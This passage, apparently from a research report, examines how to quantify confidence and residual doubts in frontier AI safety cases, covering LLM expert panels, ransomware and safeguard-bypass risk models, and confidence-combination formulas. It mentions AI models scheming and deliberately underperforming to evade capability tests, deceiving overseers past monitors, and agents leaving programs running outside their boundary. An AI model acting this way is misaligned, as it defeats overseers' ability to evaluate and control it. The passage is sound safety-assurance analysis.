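Neither method supplies the 5%. The bound takes the assessor's confidence as given, and the assessor usually has to get it by asking experts, often with the Delphi method. The experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and then estimate again. The aim is to pool their knowledge without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the result.

Barrett and colleagues tried this with language models in place of people. They set up 50 virtual experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned each one of 40 roles, such as economist or technology futurist. Every copy received the question in each round, along with a summary of the earlier answers from the second round on. The procedure stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was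 an average that gave most weight to the experts whose answers had varied least from round to round.

To check the method, they gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions had appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the forecasters had more recent information. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The virtual experts also tended to disagree more on the questions that the panel got wrong, although this pattern fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

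Good calibration does not require telling likely events from unlikely ones. If 40% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated. Barrett and colleagues attribute the panel's better score to its less extreme probabilities. A developer deciding which doubts to accept needs to tell likely doubts from unlikely ones, and keeping probabilities near the middle does not help with that.

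The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters from the cyber safety case was true. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get around the evaluators' attempts to use training to draw out its full abilities. When Barrett and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times, the standard deviation of each answer was only four to seven percentage points.

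They count this consistency as an advantage, since human experts often differ widely. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Some of the defeaters are also worded so loosely that a high probability is of little use to a decision-maker. One is that serious attacks "may stay undisclosed", which is surely true of some attacks. Metaculus questions have answers within months, but nobody may ever find out whether some of these defeaters were true, so the panel's success on Metaculus questions is weak evidence of how well it judges defeaters. A stronger model might forecast better, but the same problem would remain. Even a perfect answer would provide only the first of the three numbers. A decision-maker would still need to know how likely harm was if the defeater were true, and how bad it would be.

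Relying on human experts also has drawbacks, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, and nine agreed. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round, and Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months.

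Experts whose estimates are far from the group's should normally give wider ranges, because they have more reason to think they may be wrong. Some did this consistently, but others hardly did it at all. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied between experts from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was assumed to be. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

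Murray and colleagues put the same questions to five experts simulated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the differences compounded. In some comparisons, the humans expected AI to increase the total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did. No data show which group was closer to the truth. If the humans were closer, a developer that saves time by asking a language model instead of human experts may seriously understate its risk.

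### Step-by-step models of misuse

Scenario models of AI misuse divide the path to harm into steps that experts can estimate more easily than the total harm, and that let others see where they disagree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version developed at SaferAI, a research organisation. The modeller chooses an attacker, a target and a method of attack, then estimates how many such attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. The first estimates are for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Experts then estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain test problems.

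The ransomware scenario shows what goes into such a model. The attackers are gangs of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources. They break into firms of 75 to 250 employees through flaws in software that faces the internet, steal data, encrypt the firm's files and demand a ransom. Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate:

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million a year.

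Each of these figures is built from smaller estimates. To count the gangs, they started with about 700 groups of all sizes that carry out attacks with rented ransomware, then multiplied by their guesses at the share that are the right size, choose firms of this kind, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through this sort of flaw. Published figures bearing on the share that both steal and encrypt data ranged from 30% to 96%, and they used 40%. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400. They chose 200 because they trusted the lowest estimate more, which was based on the gang's working capacity.

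Such a model can at least be compared with outside data. If every group earned ransoms at the rate this model implies, the total would be about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. But that check covers only ransoms, and most of the damage in the model is the cost of recovery.

To include AI in the estimate, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test problems, Cybench with 40 capture-the-flag exercises and BountyBench with 40 real software flaws. The simulated experts estimated each input for attackers who had the best AI of autumn 2025. A computer then drew a value for each input from the experts' ranges, combined the values, and repeated this 100,000 times.

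| | Without AI: best guess (range) | With the best AI of autumn 2025: most likely value (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4–15%) |
| Cost of recovery | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) |
| Share of victims who pay | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) |
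| Ransom, if paid | $0.55m | $0.63m ($0.19m–$1.14m) |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $103m ($8.8m–$1.75bn) |

The two totals are almost identical, but the first is a product of best guesses and the second is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whose average is much higher. The gap between peak and average also explains why AI seems to make an attempt less likely to succeed. When Murray and colleagues compare averages, AI increases the risk in this scenario and in six of the other eight they modelled.

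The top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom, although no single input is that uncertain except at the extremes. The errors multiply as they did in the invented example, even though specialists built this model with care. When the range is this wide, it may be more honest to report only the order of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed order-of-magnitude bands in 2025, and the SaferAI methodology paper discusses their work.

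Some of the results also reflect how the estimates were made more than the actual risk. In two scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained AI. The simulated experts' estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools might hinder some attackers, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones, which by itself lowered the averages. The models leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards, both of which tend to overstate the risk. They also leave out new kinds of attack, which understates it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions but think comparisons between them can be useful.

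For a doubt about capability, the developer needs to compare two levels of ability. It could run the scenario once at the level the evaluators measured and again at the level the reviewer fears. For an AI system that can solve every problem in both test sets, the most likely damage in the ransomware scenario is $196 million a year, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Suppose a developer believed that its model was at the autumn 2025 level, where the most likely damage is $103 million, but saw a 5% chance that it was at the higher one. The doubt would add very roughly 0.05 × ($196m − $103m), or $4.6 million a year. A proper calculation would subtract averages instead of most likely values and cover more than one kind of attack. The ratio between the two levels is probably more reliable than either total, because a mistake about the original number of gangs changes both totals by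 the same proportion.

Clymer and colleagues built a different kind of model, for doubts about safeguards. It treats safeguards as a way of wasting an attacker's time. Experts estimate how many novices attempt an attack each year, how much damage a success does, how long attackers are willing to spend, and how their chance of success grows with time, both without AI and with an unprotected AI assistant. The red team's results then show how much time it takes to get past the safeguards. The yearly risk is

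number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success,

where the average is taken over the different amounts of time that attackers spend. The output is the difference between this risk with the protected assistant and the risk with no assistant at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are two attempts a year, each attacker gives up after six months, and a successful attack kills 100 people. If the chance of success is 1% without AI and 5% with an unprotected assistant, the assistant adds 2 × 100 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 8 expected deaths a year. Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes four of the six months, and the remaining two months give an attacker a 1.5% chance of success. The protected assistant then adds 2 × 100 × (0.015 − 0.01) = 1 expected death a year. A reviewer suspects that real attackers would need only one month to get past the safeguards. If five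 months of work would then give them a 4% chance of success, the assistant would add six expected deaths a year instead of one. A 5% probability that the reviewer is right therefore adds 0.05 × (6 − 1) = 0.25 expected deaths a year.

A developer can also use the model to estimate how quickly it would have to act if a doubt proved true. Clymer and colleagues simulated the safeguards failing suddenly and completely because someone had published a way around them that worked for every request. With their illustrative settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. A developer that could fix the safeguards or withdraw the assistant within one month would act in time, but a month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days to prepare.

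Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Two of its assumptions matter especially when estimating the risk from a doubt. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes. If a capable assistant encouraged more people to try, the estimate would not include the increase unless the experts had deliberately set the number of attempts high. The SaferAI models can include it because the number of attackers is one of the inputs that AI can change.

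Feakins and colleagues also work step by step, but without numbers. Their example is a model that can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because of what it learned from its training data. The developer cannot remove every relevant passage from so much data, so it uses human ratings of the model's answers to train the model to refuse harmful requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible for the risk may then accept what remains of it.

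This is quick to write and easy to follow, and it records why the developer added each measure. But Feakins and colleagues' example of a remaining risk to accept is that training on human ratings makes models more inclined to flatter their users. That is a side effect of the first measure, and they do not say how much of the weapons risk is left after both measures. Even rough figures would have made the omission obvious, because the calculation would have been missing its final result.

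Figures for single steps do exist. Feakins and colleagues say that work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reduced the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1% through deliberative alignment. A developer could put such a reduction into a scenario model, but only with evidence that the training works as well in use as it did in the tests. The developer would also need to estimate how often scheming leads to harm and how severe that harm would be.

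## Combining the doubts in a whole argument

A finished safety case usually contains several residual doubts, along with evidence that falls a little short of certainty. A decision-maker who accepts the doubts one at a time may never see their combined risk. To produce a single figure for the top claim, assessors have to decide how the doubts combine, and that decision can affect the figure more than the individual estimates do.

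### The three-part bound

Bloomfield and Rushby derive their inequality for the three kinds of residual doubt by asking, one after another, what could have gone wrong with the argument for a claim. They begin with whether the argument is deductive. Reading the upright bar as "given that", the rule of total probability gives

P(false) = P(false | deductive) × P(deductive) + P(false | not deductive) × P(not deductive).

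No probability is greater than 1, so replacing P(deductive) and P(false | not deductive) with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger:

P(false) ≤ P(false | deductive) + P(not deductive).

The last term is the chance that at least one deductiveness doubt is correct. That leaves the chance that the claim is false even though the argument is deductive. Software can rule out arguments whose parts do not fit together, so the claim could then be false only because some evidence is misleading or a step of reasoning does not hold for this system.

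The chance of either is at most the sum of the two, so

P(false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

If the three terms are 2%, 3% and 1%, the claim has at most a 6% chance of being false. The true chance may be much lower, because the derivation treats every gap in the argument as if it made the claim false. Suppose the 2% is the chance that attackers will strike more often than the developer assumed, and only a quarter of such increases would make the cyber risk unacceptable. That doubt then contributes 0.5% rather than 2%. The sum also counts some situations twice, because two doubts can be correct together, but it remains an upper bound however closely the doubts are related.

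### Adding doubts or multiplying confidence

The bound doesn't show how to get a total for evidential doubts from dozens of separate pieces of evidence. For that, Bloomfield and Rushby originally offered two methods, both of which work upwards from the evidence to the top claim. Both treat a claim as needing every one of its supports, including the side condition. If the confidences in the supports are *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, then

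- by the sum of doubts, confidence in the claim is at least 1 − [(1 − *c*₁) + … + (1 − *c*ₙ)], or zero if that is negative;
- by the product method, confidence in the claim is *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ.

Multiplying the confidence in each support gives the exact confidence in the whole argument if the supports are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from one always gives a lower limit on that confidence. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say this limit is exact under independence, but it is exact only if no two doubts can both be correct.

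They tried both methods on the seven-day claim from the cyber case. Three claims support it: monitoring detects a new kind of attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within the next five days, and the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. Using illustrative figures, confidence in these three claims came to 48%, 81% and 56%, respectively.

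The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%. They add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero. Multiplying the corresponding confidences gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%. Barrett and colleagues also allow for delays between the stages, which lowers the product to about 20%.

No decision-maker would rely on either figure, so they worked out how much confidence each part would need for the seven-day claim to reach 95%. This piece of the argument has seven parts. Each stage has its evidence and a side condition about that evidence, and there is one more side condition, that no time passes between stages. If every part has the same confidence *p*, then

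- by the sum of doubts, 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.9929;
- by the product method, *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927.

Each part therefore needs about 99.3%. If confidence in any one of them were only 95%, the other six would have to be certain. The two methods agree closely here because small doubts seldom coincide, but they diverge as the doubts grow:

| Confidence in each of the seven parts | Sum of doubts | Product |
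|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| 99% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| 90% | 30.0% | 47.8% |
| 80% | 0% | 21.0% |

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence in claims about how staff and attackers will behave, and a whole safety case has many more than seven parts. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an argument four levels deep in which every claim rests on four others. With 99% confidence in each claim at the bottom, the product method gives less than 8% confidence in the top claim, and adding up the doubts gives zero.

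Both results depend only on the number of pieces of evidence and assumptions and the assessors' confidence in each, not on the argument's structure. Adding a claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, which can penalise thoroughness. DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, requires an extra layer of detailed requirements for more critical software, so that engineers check the code against its purpose in two small steps instead of one large one. Most engineers would trust the two steps more, but the calculation reflects that only if they also assign much higher confidence to each small step than to the large one. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct the result by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such corrections are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

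### The formulas of December 2025

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two methods for general use. Confidence in the top claim always came out very low and hardly depended on the argument. They attributed this to a difference between logic and probability. Logic treats all sets of supporting claims alike, because every claim in the set has to be true. But a developer can have different reasons for using several claims. Two claims might establish the same thing by different means, so the second should raise confidence. Others might deal with separate hazards.

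Their new method is to choose a formula that fits the reason. They imagine all the ways the parent claim could be false and estimate what share of these the supporting claims rule out, giving likelier ones more weight. Confidence in the parent claim is that share multiplied by confidence in the side condition.

**Diverse support.** Suppose engineers use both testing and automated code analysis to show that a program contains no unreachable code, which could cause trouble if a fault activated it. The tests alone give them 95% confidence, and the analysis alone gives them 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. The side condition is that the methods are different enough. If the engineers are 90% confident of that, their overall confidence drops to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little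 when the side condition is weak. In this example, the extra evidence has again reduced the calculated confidence, which was 95% from testing alone, so the engineers would do better to keep that figure.

In **partitioned support**, each supporting claim covers a separate part of the problem, as the claims about known and new kinds of attack do in the cyber case. Confidence in the parent claim is the average of the confidence in the supporting claims, weighted by how much of the concern lies in each part. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three claims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%. If we are 99% confident that the list is complete and its parts do not overlap, we multiply by 99% and get 89.6%.

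In **contained support**, one supporting claim rules out everything that another does and more. The other claim then adds nothing, so confidence in the parent claim equals the higher of the confidences in the two supporting claims. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments, but taking the higher confidence also gives a cautious figure for diverse support when nobody can show that the supporting claims are independent.

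In **cumulative support**, each stage builds on the one before, so the assessors multiply their confidence in the first stage by their confidence in the second, given that the first succeeded, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby put the seven-day claim in this group, so they now consider the product, 22%, to be exact.

That is true only if the experts estimated the chance of success at each later stage assuming the earlier stages had succeeded. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may support all three stages, so prompt detection would be evidence that the later stages will go well too. If success in the earlier stages would raise confidence in revision to 90% and in removal to 70%, the product becomes 30%. Even then, the product is the chance of meeting all three deadlines, whereas the parent claim concerns only the total time. A developer that took two days to detect an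 attack, three to revise the case and one to withdraw the model would miss the first deadline but still finish in six days.

### How much depends on independence

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the formulas by applying each to three supporting claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%. For the cumulative formula, they assume 89% confidence in the second claim if the first is true, and 95% in the third if the first two are true.

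| Assumption about the three supports | Calculation | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All necessary, worst case (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% | 45% |
| All necessary and independent (product) | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| Each builds on the last (cumulative) | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76.1% | 23.9% |
| Separate parts of equal weight (partitioned) | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) ÷ 3 | 85% | 15% |
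| Separate parts weighted 50%, 20% and 30% (partitioned) | 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.80 | 86% | 14% |
| One covers all that the others do (contained) | highest of the three | 90% | 10% |
| Different routes to the same claim, independent (diverse) | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

(Bloomfield and Rushby print 86.5% for the weighted average, but their own figures give 86%.)

The doubt in the first row is 150 times the doubt in the last. Some of that gap reflects a real difference between arguments that need all their supports and arguments with diverse supports that back each other up. But assuming independence also has a much larger effect when the supports are diverse. If all three supports are necessary, confidence is 61.2% under independence and could range from 55% to 80%, depending on how far the doubts coincide. With diverse support, the doubt is 0.3% under independence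 but could be as much as 10% if the supports tend to fail together. An unjustified assumption of independence could therefore understate the doubt by a factor of more than thirty.

This matters for Google DeepMind's scheming case, which requires the model to lack only one of two abilities. Suppose assessors are 80% confident that it lacks each one. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, so confidence in the case is 96%. Now suppose half of each 20% doubt is the same worry, that the model deliberately did badly on all the tests. Confidence in the case falls to about 89%, so the doubt nearly triples even though assessors are as confident in each set of tests as before.

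The weighted average has a different weakness, which is that it can overstate confidence in the parent claim. In the table it gives 86%, although confidence in one of the supporting claims is only 80%. If the parent claim requires all three to be true, it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. The average suits a claim that the system will cope with whatever situation arises, where a rare situation deserves little weight, but not a claim that the system can cope with every situation. "Deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" seems closer to the second kind, because it is false if new kinds of attack pose an unacceptable risk, even if most attacks are of known kinds.

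The choice of formula can decide whether a risk seems acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining confidence with risk, as in the earlier example of a billion-dollar cyber incident. The yearly chance of that incident was 1 in 1,000 if the developer's claim was true and 1 in 50 if it was false. One formula gives 99.7% confidence in the claim, which makes the overall chance about 1.1 in 1,000. Another gives 55%, which makes it about 9.6 in 1,000. If the limit were 2 in 1,000, the same three estimates would lead to approval under the first formula and refusal under the second.

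When assessors don't know how closely their doubts are related, Bloomfield and Rushby advise them to try several assumptions and investigate further if the answer changes much. For complicated relationships, they recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which things depend on which, with probabilities attached. In their example, engineers derive both the software and the procedure for judging its test results from the same specification, so an error in the specification could affect both. With invented probabilities, faulty software passes the tests 33% of the time. Checking first that the specification is testable cuts this to 13%. But the probability that software is correct if it passes rises only from 99.5% to 99.9%, because they assumed from the start that it was about 98.5% likely to be correct. Someone who looked only at the final probability could easily miss how weak the tests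 were.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that records belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. It has different rules for combining independent and dependent sources, and someone has to decide which rule applies. Under the usual settings, eight observations in favour of a claim and none against give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Two independent sources of that strength combine to give a belief of 0.89 and an uncertainty of 0.11. If the sources are dependent, an averaging rule leaves the belief at 0.8 and the uncertainty at 0.2.

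### When small doubts add up

Residual doubts need similar care, because a developer can be right that each one is small and still accept too much risk. Bloomfield and Rushby sort them by severity:

- A **significant** doubt poses a risk above the limit on its own, so it cannot stay in the case as a residual doubt.
- A **minor** doubt is below the limit on its own, but many like it might together exceed the limit.
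- Minor doubts of one type are **manageable** if their number and combined severity stay below the limit.
- A doubt is **negligible** if even a large number like it would pose a risk below the limit.

Only negligible doubts and manageable minor ones may remain in a finished case. When software checks code for errors, ten warnings that people have to review might be acceptable, but not a hundred. Warnings about coding style might be negligible however many there are.

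Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident per year, and each doubt adds 5 in 100,000. Ten doubts add 5 in 10,000, which is half the limit. A hundred add about 5 in 1,000, which is five times the limit, although no single doubt is worse. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in self-driving cars. Each reason for misreading a scene may apply very rarely, but there may be so many reasons that the car's vision system fails quite often.

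The categories apply to doubts of one type at a time, so if a case contained ten types, each at half the limit, the total risk could be five times the limit. A developer should therefore also add up the risk across types.

Doubts that are minor on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks harmful requests and a monitor that looks for suspicious accounts, and each has a 5% chance of being ineffective. Assessors may call both doubts minor because the other safeguard would catch most attackers. If the doubts are independent, there is a 0.25% chance that both safeguards are ineffective, but if both rely on the same language model to recognise harmful requests, the chance could be close to 5%. Neither rating accounts for both safeguards being ineffective, so adding up the separate risks would miss that case.

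### Whether to give negligible doubts a number

After sorting the doubts, the assessors can leave the remaining ones out of the confidence calculation. Alternatively, Bloomfield and Rushby let the assessors assign each remaining doubt a number for their confidence that it will have no impact, and carry that number up through the argument with everything else. The assessors should justify the number in writing, considering how likely the doubt is to cause harm, how bad the harm could be and how often the same doubt occurs.

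The choice can make a noticeable difference. Suppose a case gives 95% confidence in its top claim before its 20 residual doubts are counted. If the assessors are 99.5% confident that each doubt will have no impact, and the doubts are independent, multiplying in those confidence levels reduces the total to about 86%. A decision-maker who saw only the 95% would not know that the accepted doubts added more uncertainty than the rest of the argument.

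However, the 99.5% figure may be only a guess, and multiplying twenty guesses together does not make them more reliable. Leaving a doubt out seems reasonable when its risk is far below the limit and there are few others like it. When there are many doubts, or one cause could make several of them true, the developer should at least run the calculation with and without them. Either way, the developer should record severity separately.

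### Graydon and Holloway's critique

A more basic objection to all these calculations is that nobody has shown they work. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined twelve methods and found no strong evidence that the results of any were trustworthy enough to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. Most of the methods' developers had offered only an example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to those examples and got implausible answers from nine of the methods. They had no suitable example to change for the other three.

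One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples applies a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2012 to a system with two known hazards. In this method, confidence that the system is safe depends partly on confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only the level of confidence in the list. The last column of the table shows the results of Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 formula for the same argument, with 90% confidence in the claims about the two hazards.

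| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Zhao and colleagues: confidence in safety | 2025 formula: confidence in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should not be 86% confident that the system is safe. The 2025 formula avoids this result because it multiplies by confidence in the side condition. Bloomfield and Rushby add that they would never calculate the last row, because assessors would already have rejected an argument with such a weak side condition.

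Bloomfield and Rushby give much the same reply to another of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, in which very weak evidence about one hazard barely affects the result because the evidence about many others is strong. In a system with 21 hazards, making the evidence about one of them very poor reduced the calculated support for safety only from 80.1% to 76.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their own formulas can have the same problem. If 19 claims of equal weight have 95% confidence and a twentieth has 10%, the average is still about 91%. But they calculate confidence only after checking that every claim is well enough supported to count as true, and the twentieth claim would fail that check.

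This answer works well when the weak claim is very weak. It is less reassuring at, say, 75%, because Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors set the threshold for counting a claim as true. The check also leaves out residual doubts, so it offers little protection against them. If the developer has misjudged the risk from one of these doubts, the average may hide the problem.

Graydon and Holloway also objected that a result can depend on how finely the developer divides the hazards. For example, two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer splits the first into ten claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, though the system hasn't changed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since a sensible division follows the nature of the problem and confidence in the smaller claims would change accordingly. A simpler answer is to have the ten claims share the original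 claim's half of the total weight, which keeps the average at 72.5%. The assessors then have to defend the weights, which are also a matter of judgement.

None of these replies supplies the evidence that Graydon and Holloway found missing. They suggested checking whether different assessors reach similar figures for the same argument, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new formulas with derivations and worked examples, but not with such checks. For frontier AI, researchers could run the first two checks now, but the third would need a record of severe accidents, which everyone wants to avoid.

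Practitioners are also sceptical of such calculations. In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases viewed them negatively and one viewed them positively. The effort they require is another obstacle. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) presents a model that estimates how this effort grows with the size of the argument, so that researchers can compare methods before asking engineers to use them.

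The two sides agree more about how to use the results than about the methods. Graydon and Holloway object to relying on calculated confidence when deciding whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly want to use it to find weak parts of an argument, compare alternative arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile. They base the case for deployment on sound reasoning and a thorough search for defeaters. A developer that released a model mainly because its combined figure met a limit would be relying on the calculation more than Bloomfield and Rushby do.

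## What can be done when a doubt has no credible number

Every calculation so far has needed numbers, and for some doubts nobody has credible ones. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to apply the steps that Assurance 2.0 requires for accepting a doubt to one open doubt from the cyber case. They chose the claim that monitoring detects a new kind of AI-enabled attack within one day. For the sake of argument, they assumed that monitoring would eventually catch the attack, leaving only the doubt about whether it would do so in time.

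To accept the doubt about monitoring, an assessor would have to estimate how likely a new kind of attack is to go unnoticed for more than a day, and how much harm it would do. But Goemans and colleagues included monitoring in the safety case because nobody can test a model for attacks that nobody yet understands. The developer can therefore accept the doubt only by estimating the harm from attacks it cannot foresee.

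The case states that no past attack of a new kind cost more than a billion dollars in the seven days after its detection. This doesn't help here, because slow monitoring adds days before detection, which the figure doesn't cover. Barrett and colleagues' panel of language models put the chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring at 71%. That doesn't help either, because even an assessor who trusted the estimate would not know how many attacks to expect or how bad they would be.

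### Why the circle may recur

Barrett and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects other harms and other kinds of safety argument. It can arise wherever a developer relies on monitoring after release to catch what it did not foresee. Their checklist for developers includes "unknown unknowns", and the example response is to admit the limits of the evidence and draw up a monitoring plan, which raises again the doubt they could not assess. Similarly, a developer who fears that a model might deceive its overseers in some way that no test has covered could use a second model to monitor it, but nobody can measure how well the second model catches tricks that nobody has thought of.

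In older industries, engineers can often avoid making the estimate themselves. Standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for car electronics specify how much rigour each level of risk requires, so engineers can justify a probability by showing that they followed the standard. Frontier AI has no such standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also finds no stable scientific consensus in the field, which it attributes to the pace of technical change, so a developer can't appeal to settled expert opinion either.

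Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, thinks the difficulty starts earlier. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too narrow, they leave out some of the risks they are responsible for, and if it is too wide, they have to answer for risks they cannot control. They then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions, usually for its intended use rather than deliberate misuse. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system immediately meets unsolved scientific problems in "agent foundations", the basic theory of what agents are and how they behave.

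The boundary between the system and its environment could cause trouble. For example, an AI agent might write a program, run it on a rented server and leave it there. If the program counts as part of the system, the developer has to monitor servers it doesn't own, but if it counts as part of the environment, the safety case may leave it out.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York want AI developers to adopt more of the established safety practices, and sooner. Long, a doctoral student in safety research there, doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply them to advanced AI. Both could be right, since starting early helps with hazards that engineers can describe, and Long is worried about the ones they can't. Long's objection is also a stronger reason to doubt estimates than to doubt precautions. Developers can cap the number of requests an account can make without a theory of agents,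 but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the probability that an agent will stay within its intended conditions without one.

### Whether a poor number is better than none

Most of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), the interview study that Barrett and colleagues cited, distrust numerical confidence. The researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts. One practitioner did not believe that people who understand a process well can reliably turn that understanding into a number. Another imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident a system would not hurt anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Ten of the 19 mentioned trouble interpreting the results. If a method gives 0.82, for example, it may be unclear whether that is enough to deploy the system, or whether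 0.87 would be.

Some argued that a number with no basis is worse than no number. Decision-makers are used to trusting engineers' figures and may trust this one too. Without it, they would have to look for other grounds for their decision.

Only two of the 19 interviewees had tried a numerical method on a real system, so the interviews are better evidence of why engineers avoid these methods than of whether the methods work. One of the two liked the method, and the other's view was unclear. The one who liked it gave experts a starting figure, even an arbitrary one, and asked how the evidence should change it. The experts found this easier than producing a figure from nothing.

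All 19 relied on review by other people, and 12 had searched for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case's argument. One organisation searching for the first time found about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases had missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix. Finding these problems didn't require putting a number on any doubt, but deciding which of the dozen to accept is harder without one.

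*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also avoids point estimates when weighing test results. It sorts the evidence into five categories: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. One reason is that point estimates would be subjective. Another is that the tests overlapped, so their results were not independent pieces of evidence. A third is that the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment, which more precise arithmetic would not settle. The categories describe how strongly the evidence favours a claim, not how probable the claim is, so they cannot replace the missing estimate.

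Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, propose not using probabilities. They point out that a number does not show how it was reached, and that once it enters a calculation, nobody can tell how weak the knowledge behind it was. They would call a claim true or false only if the evidence points clearly one way, its meaning is not in dispute, its source is trustworthy and its methods are sound. Any other claim is "uncertain", and they would not accept an argument that still contains uncertainty. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

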